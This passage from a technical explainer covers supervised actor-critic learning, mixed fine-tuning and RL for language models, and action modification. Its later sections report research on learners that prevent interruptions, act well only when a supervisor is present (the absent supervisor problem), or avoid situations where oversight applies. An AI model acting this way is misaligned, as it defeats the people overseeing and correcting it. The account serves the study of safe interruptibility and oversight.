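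The parameter k sets both how much the supervisor controls the robot and how strongly the actor learns from the supervisor. This can be a problem when a person takes over briefly to avoid an obstacle. Setting k to 0 gives them control but also trains the actor to imitate them, which they may not intend. Rosenstein and Barto wrote that they were looking for ways to weaken the supervised learning without weakening the operator's control of the robot. One option would be to give the learning rule its own weight.

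### Combining the two signals in language models

Developers of large language models (LLMs) face a similar choice about how to combine examples with reward. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the training program raises the probability of each token in a solution written by an expert, often a stronger model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several solutions, a checker scores them, and the program makes the better ones more likely. Developers usually do SFT first and then RL, but since 2025 many researchers have tried to do both at once.

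Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, add the two objectives in a method called CHORD:

loss = (1 − μ)·LRL + μ·LSFT.

Here 1 − μ plays the same role as k in the actor's update, but μ falls on a schedule from 0.9 to 0.05 over 200 training steps, whereas k depends on how familiar each state is. CHORD also has no critic. It subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so the scores need no separate scaling. If two of eight solutions are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the correct ones get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58.

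Zhang and colleagues also found that supervision can disrupt what a model already does well. When they fine-tuned a model on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with a very different style, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell, then rose above its starting level, then slipped a little. They therefore gave each expert token a second weight, p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model already assigns to it. The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, so very improbable tokens have little influence. The supervised actor-critic, by contrast, pulls the actor toward the supervisor most strongly where the two disagree most.

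Other methods set the balance differently. *SRFT* (2025) bases it on the model's entropy, which measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are, and reports a 9.0 per cent gain on mathematics over RL without prior fine-tuning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes several successors. AMFT learns the weight during training, while other methods assign each problem to one type of training based on its difficulty or whether the model can solve it.

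LUFFY, another method from 2025, is closer to the older actor-critic rule. It puts expert solutions in the same group as the model's own and compares their scores to determine how strongly the model moves towards the expert. If all the solutions in the group are correct, the comparison gives zero and the model learns nothing from the expert, just as the actor learns nothing under the older rule when δ = 0.

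The evidence that such mixtures beat training in sequence is weaker than it first appeared. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of the reported advantage to programming errors in the fine-tuning baseline. The main error was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a program split a batch of examples into pieces to save memory, the library passed on only the gradient from the first piece. The mixed methods ran on different software, so this error did not affect them. A second error gave examples of different lengths the wrong weights. Fixing both errors raised the average score of fine-tuning alone from 48.3 to 54.0 across six tests.

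Limozin and colleagues then compared the corrected sequence, SFT followed by 500 steps of RL, with five mixed methods on two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and ran the sequence three times with different random starting conditions. On six mathematics tests, the Qwen model averaged 57.0 with the sequence and 53.2 with SRFT, the best mixed method. With only 50 steps of RL, the sequence still averaged 55.6. The gap between the full sequence and the mixed methods was much larger for Llama, at 43.7 against 21.5 on five tests.

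The comparison is limited because Limozin and colleagues retrained only LUFFY and one other mixed method, once each, and took the remaining scores from the original papers. SRFT still scored higher on tests outside mathematics, 62.5 against 59.9. The five methods did not include CHORD, which Zhang and colleagues had found to beat the sequence when they used a model already trained to follow instructions and only 5,000 expert solutions in mathematics. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) also reports that the early advantage from fine-tuning fades during the later RL. A mixed stage might still help after proper fine-tuning, but none of the five methods included that combination.

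These results do not carry over directly to a ship or a robot arm, because the supervisor in language-model training usually supplies text to learn from and does not share control. Limozin and colleagues say Llama did poorly under mixed training because it could solve hardly any problems at first, so it earned little reward and its own attempts gave it almost nothing to learn from. After fine-tuning, RL started with about 60 per cent of the possible reward. In the supervised actor-critic, the supervisor steers the ship to the goal on the first trial, so the critic receives useful rewards immediately. The supervisor also proposes actions for the states the ship reaches, while a fixed set of expert solutions does not show the model how to continue after its own mistakes.

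Prefix-RFT, one of the five mixed methods, comes closest to sharing control. Each solution starts with the expert's text and the model writes the rest, much as if k were 0 for the opening tokens and 1 afterwards. Its reported average on Llama was 17.0, far below the 33.9 that Limozin and colleagues obtained from fine-tuning alone.

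## What the supervisor does to exploration

An actor can learn from reward only about the actions that reach the environment, in the states where they happen. Under shared control, the supervisor shifts the centre of the actions tried, narrows their spread, and changes which states the ship or robot visits.

### The centre and the spread

The exploratory action is the greedy action plus noise, so the composite action can also be written as

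a = k·aA + (1 − k)·aS + k·noise.

Suppose again that the actor's greedy heading is 20 degrees and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 10 degrees. On its own, the actor steers between 10 and 30 degrees about two times in three. If the supervisor proposes 50 degrees and k is 0.25, the headings centre on 42.5 degrees and about two in three fall between 40 and 45. The spread shrinks from σ to kσ, here from 10 degrees to 2.5. After the ship's first trial, when k along the route is 0.02, the spread is only 0.2 degrees, and at k = 0 the ship doesn't explore.

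The narrow spread protects the ship, but it slows learning from reward by more than the factor k alone would. With k = 0.02, noise of 6 degrees changes the ship's heading by only 0.12 degrees, so it hardly affects the TD error. The update rule then multiplies the reward part by k again. For small heading changes, the useful part of the update is therefore about k² times its size at full autonomy, which is 1/16 at k = 0.25 and 1/2,500 at k = 0.02. The rule multiplies the rest of the TD error, which comes from chance and the critic's poor estimates, by k only once. In early trials, the actor therefore mostly copies the supervisor while the critic learns, and the actor's own exploration starts to matter later.

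Random switching is the variant for actions that cannot be averaged. With k = 0.25, one decision in four uses the actor's action with its full 10 degrees of noise, and the other three follow the supervisor exactly. The average heading is still 42.5 degrees, but the standard deviation is about 14 degrees instead of 2.5, because the headings cluster around 20 and 50 degrees. Executing the actor's proposals unmodified tests them properly but exposes the ship to their full risk.

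Designers often reduce the noise over time as well. In Rosenstein and Barto's simulated arm, it shrank by 0.1 per cent after each trial. Along a regular route, k reaches 1 after about 51 trials, when the noise still has 95 per cent of its original strength. Exploration therefore grows from nothing to a peak at about that point, then fades with the noise, which falls below 1 per cent of its original strength by trial 5,000.

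### The states the learner visits

*Dynamic Action Interpolation* (Cao, 2025) used the same blending formula but never trained the learner to copy the guide, so any benefit must come from the actions tried and the states visited. The learner's share of control rises steadily from 0 to 1. On a simulated humanoid, the guided learner averaged a score of 1,861 after 250,000 steps, against 349 for the same learner without a guide.

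The scores varied widely across the six guided runs, with a standard deviation of 1,532. The comparison also doesn't count the training needed to produce the guide, which Cao made by imitating an agent that had already trained for 500,000 steps. A simple hand-written controller would avoid most of that training.

Cao's explanation is that the guide takes the learner to more valuable states, where the critic gets better data. He approximates the visited states as a weighted average of the guide's usual states, with weight 1 − k, and the learner's, with weight k. This would be exact if the program randomly chose either the guide or the learner to control each whole episode. Blending their actions can instead lead to states that both would have avoided on their own, such as the water just in front of the rock in the earlier example.

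If a supervisor always follows the same route, the critic also learns nothing about the areas off that route. For one comparison, Rosenstein and Barto started the supervised ship at random points in a 6 by 4 kilometre area so that its routes covered more water. They also warn that a human supervisor's controls can limit what the actor can learn from. If the interface lets the operator move only some of a robot's joints at a time, the actor has difficulty learning to coordinate all of them.

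### Suggestions and warnings

A supervisor can suggest a promising action or warn against an unpromising one. A suggestion usually carries more information. A suggested heading of 50 degrees picks out one direction, whereas a warning against headings within 15 degrees of a rock leaves 330 degrees open. The blending formula accepts only suggestions, because it needs a single action aS. To keep the ship off the rock, the supervisor has to suggest a heading to one side of it.

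*Autonomous Agent Learning using an Actor-Critic Algorithm and Behavior Models* (Uc Cetina, 2008) used a supervisor's suggestions to restrict the learner's choice of actions. The task was dribbling in simulated robot soccer, where a player has to run with the ball without losing it or colliding with it. The supervisor was a pair of neural networks trained on 18,000 examples from a strong team's games. They predicted how hard to run and kick, on scales from −100 to 100, but their error of 15 units was too large for them to control a player directly.

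The learner had to choose its greedy action within a distance B of the supervisor's suggestion. It also tried random actions from the full range with a probability of 0.3, so the restriction never ruled out any action. After 100,000 practice episodes, an ordinary actor-critic dribbled about 2 metres, and the supervised version with B = 15 dribbled just under 5. With B = 10, however, the supervised version did worse than the ordinary actor-critic.

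Uc Cetina's explanation is that the narrower range was too tight for such an inaccurate supervisor. If a suggestion can be off by 15 units, the best action may well lie outside a range of 10. When he used a more flexible network for the value estimates, B = 10 worked as well as B = 15.

Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, studied a supervisor that only disables certain actions and lets the learner choose freely among the rest. Such a supervisor may disable an action that the best policy needs. Methods such as Q-learning are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Chen proved that the supervisor preserves this condition if and only if, for each action in each state, some permitted path reaches that state and allows that action there.

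A supervisor that always forbids the same action in the same state fails this test, but one whose decision depends on how the learner got there may pass. Chen's example is a four-by-four grid, with the start at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, in which the learner may not move right twice in a row. After moving right from the start, it cannot immediately move right again, but it can reach the same square by going down, right and up, and then move right. The same is true elsewhere in the grid, so the supervisor passes.

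Suppose the learner may move right only immediately after moving down. No downward move ends in the top row, so the learner can never try moving right there, and the supervisor fails Chen's condition. This may not matter in practice. The learner can still reach the goal in six moves, the fewest possible, by alternating between down and right. If every move carries the same penalty, it can therefore still find a best route from the start. Chen's condition preserves the learner's ability to learn about the whole grid, which some tasks don't require.

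Checking the condition requires a finite environment with known, predictable responses, and a robot arm does not meet that requirement. The condition also does not indicate how long learning takes. With bell-curve noise and any k above 0, every heading has some chance of occurring, but the chance can be negligible. In the earlier example with k = 0.25, a heading of 90 degrees is 19 standard deviations from the centre, so the ship would never take it in practice.

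### Less variance, more bias

Blending can also make learning more consistent across runs. Cheng and colleagues proved a theorem about this for their mixture of a learned policy and a controller, in which the weight λ corresponds to k = 1/(1 + λ).

The variance in the theorem is not the exploration noise. A learner uses a limited number of trials to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to change its policy. Two learners that start with the same policy will therefore differ slightly after an update. The controller's action is the same for both, so only the learner's part of the blend varies:

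variance of the blended policy = k² × variance of the learner's policy.

At k = 0.25, the variance falls to one sixteenth. If the standard deviation of the learners' headings in some state were 8 degrees across runs, that of the blended headings would be 2 degrees.

The cost is bias, the distance between the blended policy and the best one. Once the learner has converged, this distance is at most

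(1 − k) × the controller's distance from the best policy.

At k = 0.25, the blended heading may still be up to three quarters as far from the best heading as the controller's. Suppose the best heading is 90 degrees and the controller steers 50. If the learner settles on 90, the blend is 60 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of the best heading, compared with 40 for the controller alone. A learner trained only on reward may reduce this bias by compensating for the controller. If the learner steered 210 degrees, the blend would be exactly 90.

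The bias bound doesn't strictly apply to blended headings. Its proof averages the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action, which describes switching randomly between them, whereas the variance proof averages the actions themselves. The bias proof also measures distance by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. By that measure, a policy that always steers 60 degrees is as far as possible from one that always steers 90. The same fraction does hold for distances in degrees, as in the example.

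The variance result assumes that the learning steps are small and the same size with and without the controller, and that the exploration noise has constant width. It also assumes that the gradient estimates are equally variable in both cases, which is doubtful because the controller changes the states the learner visits. The bias bound assumes that the learner would reach at least a locally optimal policy without the controller.

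Both results concern the policy, not the reward it earns. Steering 30 degrees off the best heading might delay a ship by a few seconds in open water, but could wreck it near a rock. Cheng and colleagues measured reward in their experiments, partly because learners that use deep neural networks often fail to converge.

Fixed weights in the middle of the range gave the best results. In pole balancing, the best λ was about 4, which gives the learner a fifth of the control. In a task where a car had to save fuel while keeping its distance in a line of traffic, the best λ was about 5, which gives the learner a sixth. Performance was poor and varied widely between runs when λ was much smaller. When λ was much larger, performance varied little, but the controller restricted the learner too much.

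In the supervised actor-critic, k rises during learning, so blending reduces variance most in the early trials, when the actor is least reliable. At k = 1, this reduction disappears, along with the bias that blending causes directly.

### When guidance hides the best solution

While k is below 1, the arm may be unable to perform some actions. Suppose the supervisor commands the simulated arm's top speed of 0.5 radians per second and the actor commands full speed in reverse. The blended speed is then 0.5 − k. At k = 0.25, the joint must therefore keep moving forwards at 0.25 radians per second or more. It cannot pause until k reaches 0.5, or swing backwards until k exceeds 0.5, even if the best solution requires it.

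The same problem applies to whole paths. Cheng and colleagues describe a region around the controller's path that the blended policy can explore. This region widens as the learner's share of control grows. The learner can find the optimal path if that path lies inside the region. Otherwise, the policy remains sub-optimal however long the learner trains.

Rosenstein and Barto's visit-counting rule makes it hard for the learner to explore beyond the familiar region. If a ship strays more than half a kilometre from its regular route, k may return to 0, and the ship then follows the supervisor's heading without noise. The learner therefore explores least in the states it has visited least. The familiar region can still grow, but only a little with each trial.

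Full autonomy removes the limit on the actor's actions, but the actor keeps what it has learned. Suppose an island lies between the ship and the goal, and the supervisor always passes it on the left, although the right side is faster. By the time k reaches 1, the actor has learned the left route. Steering a few degrees further right only brings the ship closer to the shore, so small experiments don't lead the actor to switch sides. The left route is a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change improves.

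Something similar may have happened with the simulated arm. The supervisor's straight path required 258 newton-metre-seconds of effort. After 5,000 trials, two example runs required 228 and 229, but the best solution that Rosenstein and Barto observed required only 216. In both examples, the learned movement stayed close to the supervisor's path, and effort fell because the second joint moved differently around it. Rosenstein and Barto attribute the difficulty to the task's many local optima, which the learner moved among until the noise faded. Only a comparison with a different supervisor could show how much the guidance contributed.

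### Guides that withdraw

Several recent methods steer data collection with a guide at first, then remove the guide. *UniBYD* (2025), a method for training robot hands, blends the learner's action with one from an expert demonstration and steadily lowers the expert action's weight from 1 to 0. The drone controller in *Cascaded TD3-PID Hybrid Controller for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking in Wind Disturbance Environments* (2026) switches at random between the learner and a network that imitates a conventional feedback controller. The probability of choosing the learner rises after every step until the learner has full control.

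*Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Imitation Guidance* (2025) uses demonstrations only to shape the exploration noise and leaves the learner's objective unchanged. The guided noise fades over time or stops once the learner succeeds often enough. Otherwise, it could pull the learner back towards the demonstrations after the learner has surpassed them.

*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the guide and the learner take turns in blocks of 100 steps. Longer turns avoid the zigzags that can result from switching at every decision, and make it easier to tell whether the guide or the learner is doing better. The program adjusts the guide's share of the blocks based on this comparison and applies a small penalty for using the guide.

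On 25 simulated control tasks, their learner reached a target score in fewer steps than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses no guide, with a median speed-up of 2.55 times. As in Cao's experiment, most of the guides were themselves trained policies, and the step count excludes their training.

The penalty for using the guide was necessary. Without it, the guide kept some control to the end in 13 of the 25 tasks and held performance at its own level, because nothing in the program favored removing a guide that was merely as good as the learner. If the penalty was too high, the guide lost control before it had helped much. Affinita and colleagues also tried withdrawing the guide on a fixed timetable, over 1, 2.5 and 5 million steps, but no single choice worked well on all tasks.

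A guide can help even if it never reaches the goal itself. Affinita and colleagues tested this on a simulated frozen lake, where a moving point had to cross slippery ice and avoid the holes that made up a third of the squares. The only reward was at the far side. The guide followed the shortest path on a map but ignored the slipping, so it always fell into a hole. PPO alone never left the start. The guided learner reached the goal in 98.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 28 per cent for the best of the other guided methods.

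The guide's failed attempts still took the learner much further across the ice than its own exploration would have. The learner then kept the guide's general route and learned to steer around the holes. The guide had the right route but poor control, so the test does not show whether a learner could recover from a guide that led it the wrong way round the lake.

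## What the actor converges to

Rosenstein and Barto did not prove that their learner converges. In his dissertation, Rosenstein left even the narrower question of stable learning to future work. He suggested starting with a provably stable controller and keeping it as the supervisor throughout, but noted that guaranteeing stability for the supervisor and actor together would also require constraints on exploration and on the transfer of control. Convergence proofs exist for actor-critics without a supervisor, but the supervised design violates several of their conditions.

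### Proofs for learners without a supervisor

Konda and Tsitsiklis proved convergence for a learner with a finite number of states and actions. Its actor gives every action a probability that changes smoothly with the actor's parameters. Their proof requires that the system can get from any state to any other, whatever those parameters are. The critic estimates the values of state-action pairs, using features that the designer derives from the actor's formula.

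The step sizes must also shrink, but their sum must be infinite so that the learner can travel as far as it needs to, and the sum of their squares must be finite so that the noise dies out. The actor's steps must become negligible next to the critic's, so that the critic evaluates a policy that barely changes. For example, the critic's step size could be 1/t^(2/3) and the actor's 1/t, where t counts the updates. After 1,000 updates these are 1/100 and 1/1,000, and after a million they are 1/10,000 and 1/1,000,000.

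If the actor's parameters also stay within bounds and the critic's eligibility traces don't fade, the gradient of the actor's performance goes to zero. If the traces fade, the proof shows only that the gradient repeatedly falls below some threshold, which is small if the traces fade slowly enough. A zero gradient usually means a local optimum, and Konda and Tsitsiklis did not expect a gradient method to guarantee more.

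Later proofs show the actor reaching the best policy overall, under stricter conditions. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* that a learner whose actor and critic learn at similar rates gets within ε of the best possible total reward after a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. Under the best earlier proof for this type of learner, it took eight times as many, and no algorithm can improve on the factor of four.

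This result requires a finite table of states and actions, sufficient exploration, and some chance of starting in each state. Without varied starts, the learner may stop at a local solution. Rosenstein and Barto's supervised learner always started the ship at the same point.

*Global Optimality of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic under Continuous State-Action Space* (2025) covers real-valued states and actions, but only for the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem in which the system responds linearly and the penalty grows with the square of the error. The ship and the robot arm do not fit this description. *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2026) instead gives a lower bound on the probability that the actor's parameters enter a given region by a certain step and never leave it.

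Some of the gaps between these proofs and Rosenstein's program are unrelated to supervision. He kept the step sizes constant, so the actor's policy never fully settles. This is normal in practice, and Kumar and colleagues point out that working programs rarely use widely separated learning rates.

Shared control adds further problems. While k is rising, the composite policy changes even if the actor's parameters don't, so the critic has to track a target that moves with both k and those parameters. Where k is 0, the policy lacks the exploration that the proofs require. The supervised term can also make the actor converge where the reward gradient isn't zero.

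All of these problems disappear in a region where k has reached 1 and stays there. The learner is then an ordinary actor-critic, and supervision has determined only its starting point. While k is below 1, the actor moves toward a different equilibrium.

### One state, worked through

The calculation below applies Rosenstein's update rule to a task with a single decision, which is simple enough to solve exactly. It does not come from his work with Barto, who published no analysis of this kind.

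Suppose the ship chooses a heading once, receives a reward, and the trial ends. The reward is

r = −(c/2)·(a − a\*)²,

where a is the heading it steers, a\* is the best heading and c sets how quickly the reward falls off on either side. The supervisor always proposes aS, and k is fixed. Let D = a\* − aS be the distance from the supervisor's heading to the best one, and d = aA − aS the distance from the supervisor's heading to the actor's. For simplicity, headings are ordinary numbers that don't wrap around at 360 degrees.

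If n is the exploratory noise, with mean 0 and variance σ², the ship steers aS + k·d + k·n. The reward part of the update is proportional to k·δ·n. Its average over the noise is

k²σ²c·(D − k·d).

The factor k² comes from both the narrower noise and the smaller weight on reward. The critic's estimate cancels out of the average, so a wrong estimate makes learning more erratic but doesn't change where the actor converges.

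The supervised part of the update is proportional to −(1 − k)·d. The actor settles where the two parts cancel:

d = k²σ²c·D / ((1 − k) + k³σ²c).

With k = 0.5 and σ²c = 1, this gives d = 0.25·D / 0.625 = 0.4·D, so the actor settles 40% of the way from the supervisor's heading to the best one, however long this training continues. If the supervisor steers 50 degrees and the best heading is 90, the actor settles on 66 degrees and the ship steers 58 on average.

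σ²c measures how strongly learning from reward pulls the actor away from the supervisor's example. It equals twice the average reward that an actor steering alone around the best heading loses because of the noise. The table gives the resting points in degrees for two values of σ²c and for an actor that learns only from reward.

| k | Actor, σ²c = 1 | Ship, σ²c = 1 | Actor, σ²c = 16 | Ship, σ²c = 16 | Actor, reward only |
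|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53.3 | 50.8 | 90 | 60 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 58 | 114 | 82 | 130 |
| 0.75 | 83.5 | 75.1 | 101.4 | 88.6 | 103.3 |
| 0.9 | 89.1 | 85.2 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

When σ²c is 1 or less, the actor reaches the best heading only at k = 1. When σ²c is larger, the actor also reaches it at k²σ²c = 1, as in the row for k = 0.25, and overshoots it for values of k between that one and 1. It overshoots because it is compensating for the supervisor, whose heading pulls the blend back towards 50 degrees.

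Without the supervised term, nothing limits this compensation, so the actor settles at d = D/k, where the blended heading is exactly right. At k = 0.25, the actor outputs a heading of 210 degrees so that the ship's heading is 90. The older update rule leads to the same point because a constant supervisor's influence averages out under it.

If the supervisor is suddenly removed, the ship follows the actor's heading. At k = 0.5 and σ²c = 1, the heading improves from 58 to 66 degrees. At σ²c = 16, it changes from 82 to 114 degrees, which increases the error from 8 degrees to 24 and the resulting loss of reward ninefold. In this example, sudden removal makes the heading worse whenever k²σ²c is greater than 2.

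The actor's resting point also depends on the units of reward. If the designer makes the unit one-sixteenth as large, σ²c rises from 1 to 16 and the resting point at k = 0.5 moves from 66 to 114 degrees, although the task is the same. Scaling the TD error therefore affects what the actor learns as well as how fast it learns.

A gradual handover avoids the jump if the actor keeps learning. As k rises to 1, every resting point in the table moves to 90 degrees, and the actor follows with some delay. At k = 0.5, σ²c = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each visit removes on average about 6 per cent of the remaining distance to the resting point, so halving that distance takes 11 visits. On the ship's regular route, k climbs from 0.5 to 1 in about 26 visits. The actor would therefore still be some way from 90 degrees when the supervisor withdrew, and would have to learn the rest from reward alone.

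### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

With more than one state, the supervisor also affects what happens later in the voyage. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a general model of this. The usual model of reinforcement learning, a *Markov decision process*, consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In that model, the environment receives the action the policy selects. Langlois and Everitt add a function PA(a | π, s), the probability that action a is carried out in state s when the learner's policy is π.

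They call π the *virtual policy* and the resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*. In a supervised actor-critic with fixed k, the virtual policy is the actor's policy and the empirical policy is the composite policy. The model also covers worn motors, hard limits on actions, and overseers who inspect the policy before letting it act.

Reinforcement learning algorithms optimize several objectives that all lead to an optimal policy when nobody modifies the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt showed that these objectives can lead to different policies when somebody does.

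*Reward maximisation* means choosing the policy π that brings the most total reward, given any modification of its actions before they reach the environment. Evolution strategies do this by trying out whole policies, comparing their total rewards and keeping variations of the better ones. The reward-maximising policy is by definition the best one for a world that includes the modification.

Under the other objectives, the policy picks the action with the highest value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after carrying out action a in state s. *Bellman optimality*, the objective of Q-learning, requires

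Q(s, a) = the expected value of r + γ·max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state. Nothing in this equation depends on PA, so its solution is the same as in a world without the modification.

Sarsa replaces the maximum in Q-learning with the value of one particular next action, a′. If a′ comes from the learner's own policy, the objective is the *virtual policy value*, and the solution again does not account for the modification. If a′ is the action the environment actually receives, the objective is the *empirical policy value*, and Q(s, a) correctly gives the reward for carrying out a now and leaving later actions open to modification. But the policy still picks its present action as if that action were certain to be carried out.

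| Objective | Example | Adapts to later modifications | Adapts to modification of the present action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

The single-decision task shows the differences in the last column. At k = 0.25, an actor that maximises reward would choose 210 degrees to make the ship steer 90. An actor with any of the other three objectives would choose 90 degrees, because that is the best heading for the ship to steer, and the ship would steer 60.

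A warehouse robot in Orseau and Armstrong (2016), *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrates the other column. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Leaving aside how long each job takes, going out earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. A learner that adapts to later modifications therefore stays indoors, even though the designer considers the outdoor job more important, while one that does not adapt keeps going out and getting shut down.

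Langlois and Everitt tested the four types of algorithm in a small environment with a supervisor and a flawed reward, where the behaviour the designer intended earned about 2 points. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor stopped them every time, so they lost 3 points. Empirical Sarsa avoided the situation in which the supervisor could step in, and earned about 1 point. The evolution strategy scored highest because it learned to behave well only where the supervisor checked. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring algorithms may be preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

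Langlois and Everitt also proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge if every action is carried out in every state infinitely often. Ordinary exploration no longer ensures this, because a supervisor may block an action each time the learner tries it. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but they constructed an example in which no solution exists.

### Where the supervised actor-critic fits

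Langlois and Everitt did not study the supervised actor-critic, so its place in their scheme has to be inferred. It resembles empirical Sarsa in that its critic estimates the value of the composite policy. The actor therefore learns to avoid stretches of water where the supervisor will steer badly, because the critic assigns them low values, and to head for stretches where the supervisor will steer well.

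The actor goes further than empirical Sarsa because its reward term also adapts to modification of the present action. The term compares the TD error with the noise in the actor's own proposal, not with the heading the ship steered. The supervisor therefore acts as part of the actor's environment, like the water and the hull. Langlois and Everitt observe that even Q-learning adapts to modifications if it records the action before the change instead of after it. The single-decision task confirms that the reward term adapts in this way, since the term leads to the reward maximiser's 210 degrees.

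The supervised term works against this compensation. In a state where the supervisor always overrides the actor, the actor learns only to copy the supervisor. In the states leading up to that one, where k is higher, the actor still learns from reward whether to enter it.

This placement is uncertain for two reasons. In the model, the modification depends only on the policy and the current state, whereas k also depends on how often the ship has visited that state. Policy-gradient methods, which include the reward term, can also behave unexpectedly. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with a modification that favored actions the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE averaged −0.54, while the evolution strategy averaged 0.55 and the others −0.46. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

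### Interruptions that leave no trace

Orseau and Armstrong asked when an operator can repeatedly override a learner without affecting what it eventually learns. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if its own policy converges to the one that would be best if it were never interrupted again. The warehouse robot would then keep going out to fetch boxes, however often the operator had carried it inside.

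Q-learning has this property, but ordinary Sarsa does not, for the reasons in the table. The virtual version of Sarsa gains it with one change. When an interruption determines the next action, the program updates its estimate with an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead.

The proof for Q-learning doesn't allow interruptions to be guaranteed from the start, because a learner that the operator always stops at the same place never finds out what lies beyond it. The program must therefore sometimes let the learner continue. In one version, it carries out a requested interruption on the Nth visit to a state with a probability of at most 1 − 1/√N, a limit that reaches 90 per cent at 100 visits and 99 per cent at 10,000. The learner's random exploration must fade slowly enough that it keeps trying every action indefinitely when the program lets it continue.

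When k = 0 in the supervised actor-critic, the supervisor is certain to interrupt the actor. The actor then learns nothing from reward, and the override also trains it to imitate the supervisor. Meanwhile, the critic learns the value of being overridden. The design is therefore probably not safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. They were unsure whether all policy-search methods can be made safely interruptible.

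*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) compared an actor-critic called A2C with Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning. In one task, the learner had a 50 per cent chance of an interruption that kept it from its goal. A2C learned to prevent the interruption. Rainbow ignored it, but only after a small change to the program made it learn from the action carried out instead of the one it had proposed. Through its reward term, the supervised actor-critic learns from the proposed action, as Rainbow did before the change.

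### Handing over control

An actor's results under supervision may not predict how it performs alone, which only trials at k = 1 measure. In the extreme case, with the reward-only actor at k = 0.25, the ship steers a perfect 90 degrees while the supervisor contributes and 210 degrees once it stops. The supervised term makes such large errors less likely, but the actor's own heading can also end up better than the blended one.

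Over a whole voyage, the critic's estimates can mislead the actor in a similar way. Suppose a narrow passage takes 20 steps and the open route takes 30. The supervisor always gets through the passage, but the actor alone would run aground half the time, losing 100 steps each time. Under supervision, the critic values the passage at −20 and the open route at −30, so the actor learns to head for the passage. Without the supervisor, the passage is worth −70 on average, but the critic can correct its estimate only after the ship has run aground a few times.

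Copying reduces this danger if the actor learns to steer through the passage as the supervisor does. The visit-counting rule also helps, because control passes to the actor in small steps and the critic can adjust. Neither helps much if the supervisor leaves suddenly, for example because a radio link fails.

Research on safety filters avoids the problem by never removing the filter. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment during training in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). They prove that if the filter catches every unsafe action and changes no safe one, any algorithm that converges in an ordinary environment also converges in the filtered one. Under the same conditions, the best policy it can find there, run through the same filter, is as good as the best safe policy. In their tests, the filtered learners never broke a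 safety rule during training and finished with scores at least as high as those of unfiltered learners.

Much of this reasoning would also apply to a supervisor with a constant k, because the ship and supervisor together would form an unchanging environment. But the best result would not be guaranteed, because blending also changes safe actions and can make good ones unavailable. A rising k breaks the assumption that the environment doesn't change.

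Newer work on filters also keeps them in place after training. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), using the same filter in training and deployment is critical, because the policy has learned to avoid unnecessary corrections from that filter. *FAITH* (2026) likewise trains the policy through its filter so that the policy adapts to the interventions, and deploys the two together. A policy that has not adapted may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, and Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made the system oscillate. Adapting to the supervisor therefore helps while the supervisor stays in place, but it is a risk in a design like Rosenstein and Barto's, where the supervisor is meant to be gone by the end.

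A more serious mismatch can arise if the learner can detect whether the supervisor is present. Leike and colleagues call this the *absent supervisor* problem. In their test, the learner earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 per step. A short cut crossed a marked square, where the learner lost 30 points if the supervisor was present and nothing otherwise. The supervisor was present in half the episodes, and the learner could see whether it was there. The designers wanted the learner to take the long way every time. After a million training steps, both A2C and Rainbow had learned to take the long way when the supervisor was present and the short cut when it was absent, so an evaluator who watched only supervised episodes would not have seen the problem.

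The actor in Rosenstein's ship task could not learn to behave differently when the supervisor was absent, because it received only the ship's position and its reward didn't depend on the supervisor's presence. A robot with cameras might see its operator leave the room. If the operator also gives rewards or penalties, the robot's actor could learn one behaviour for when the operator is present and another for when the operator is absent.

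## Experiments with a feedback controller as supervisor

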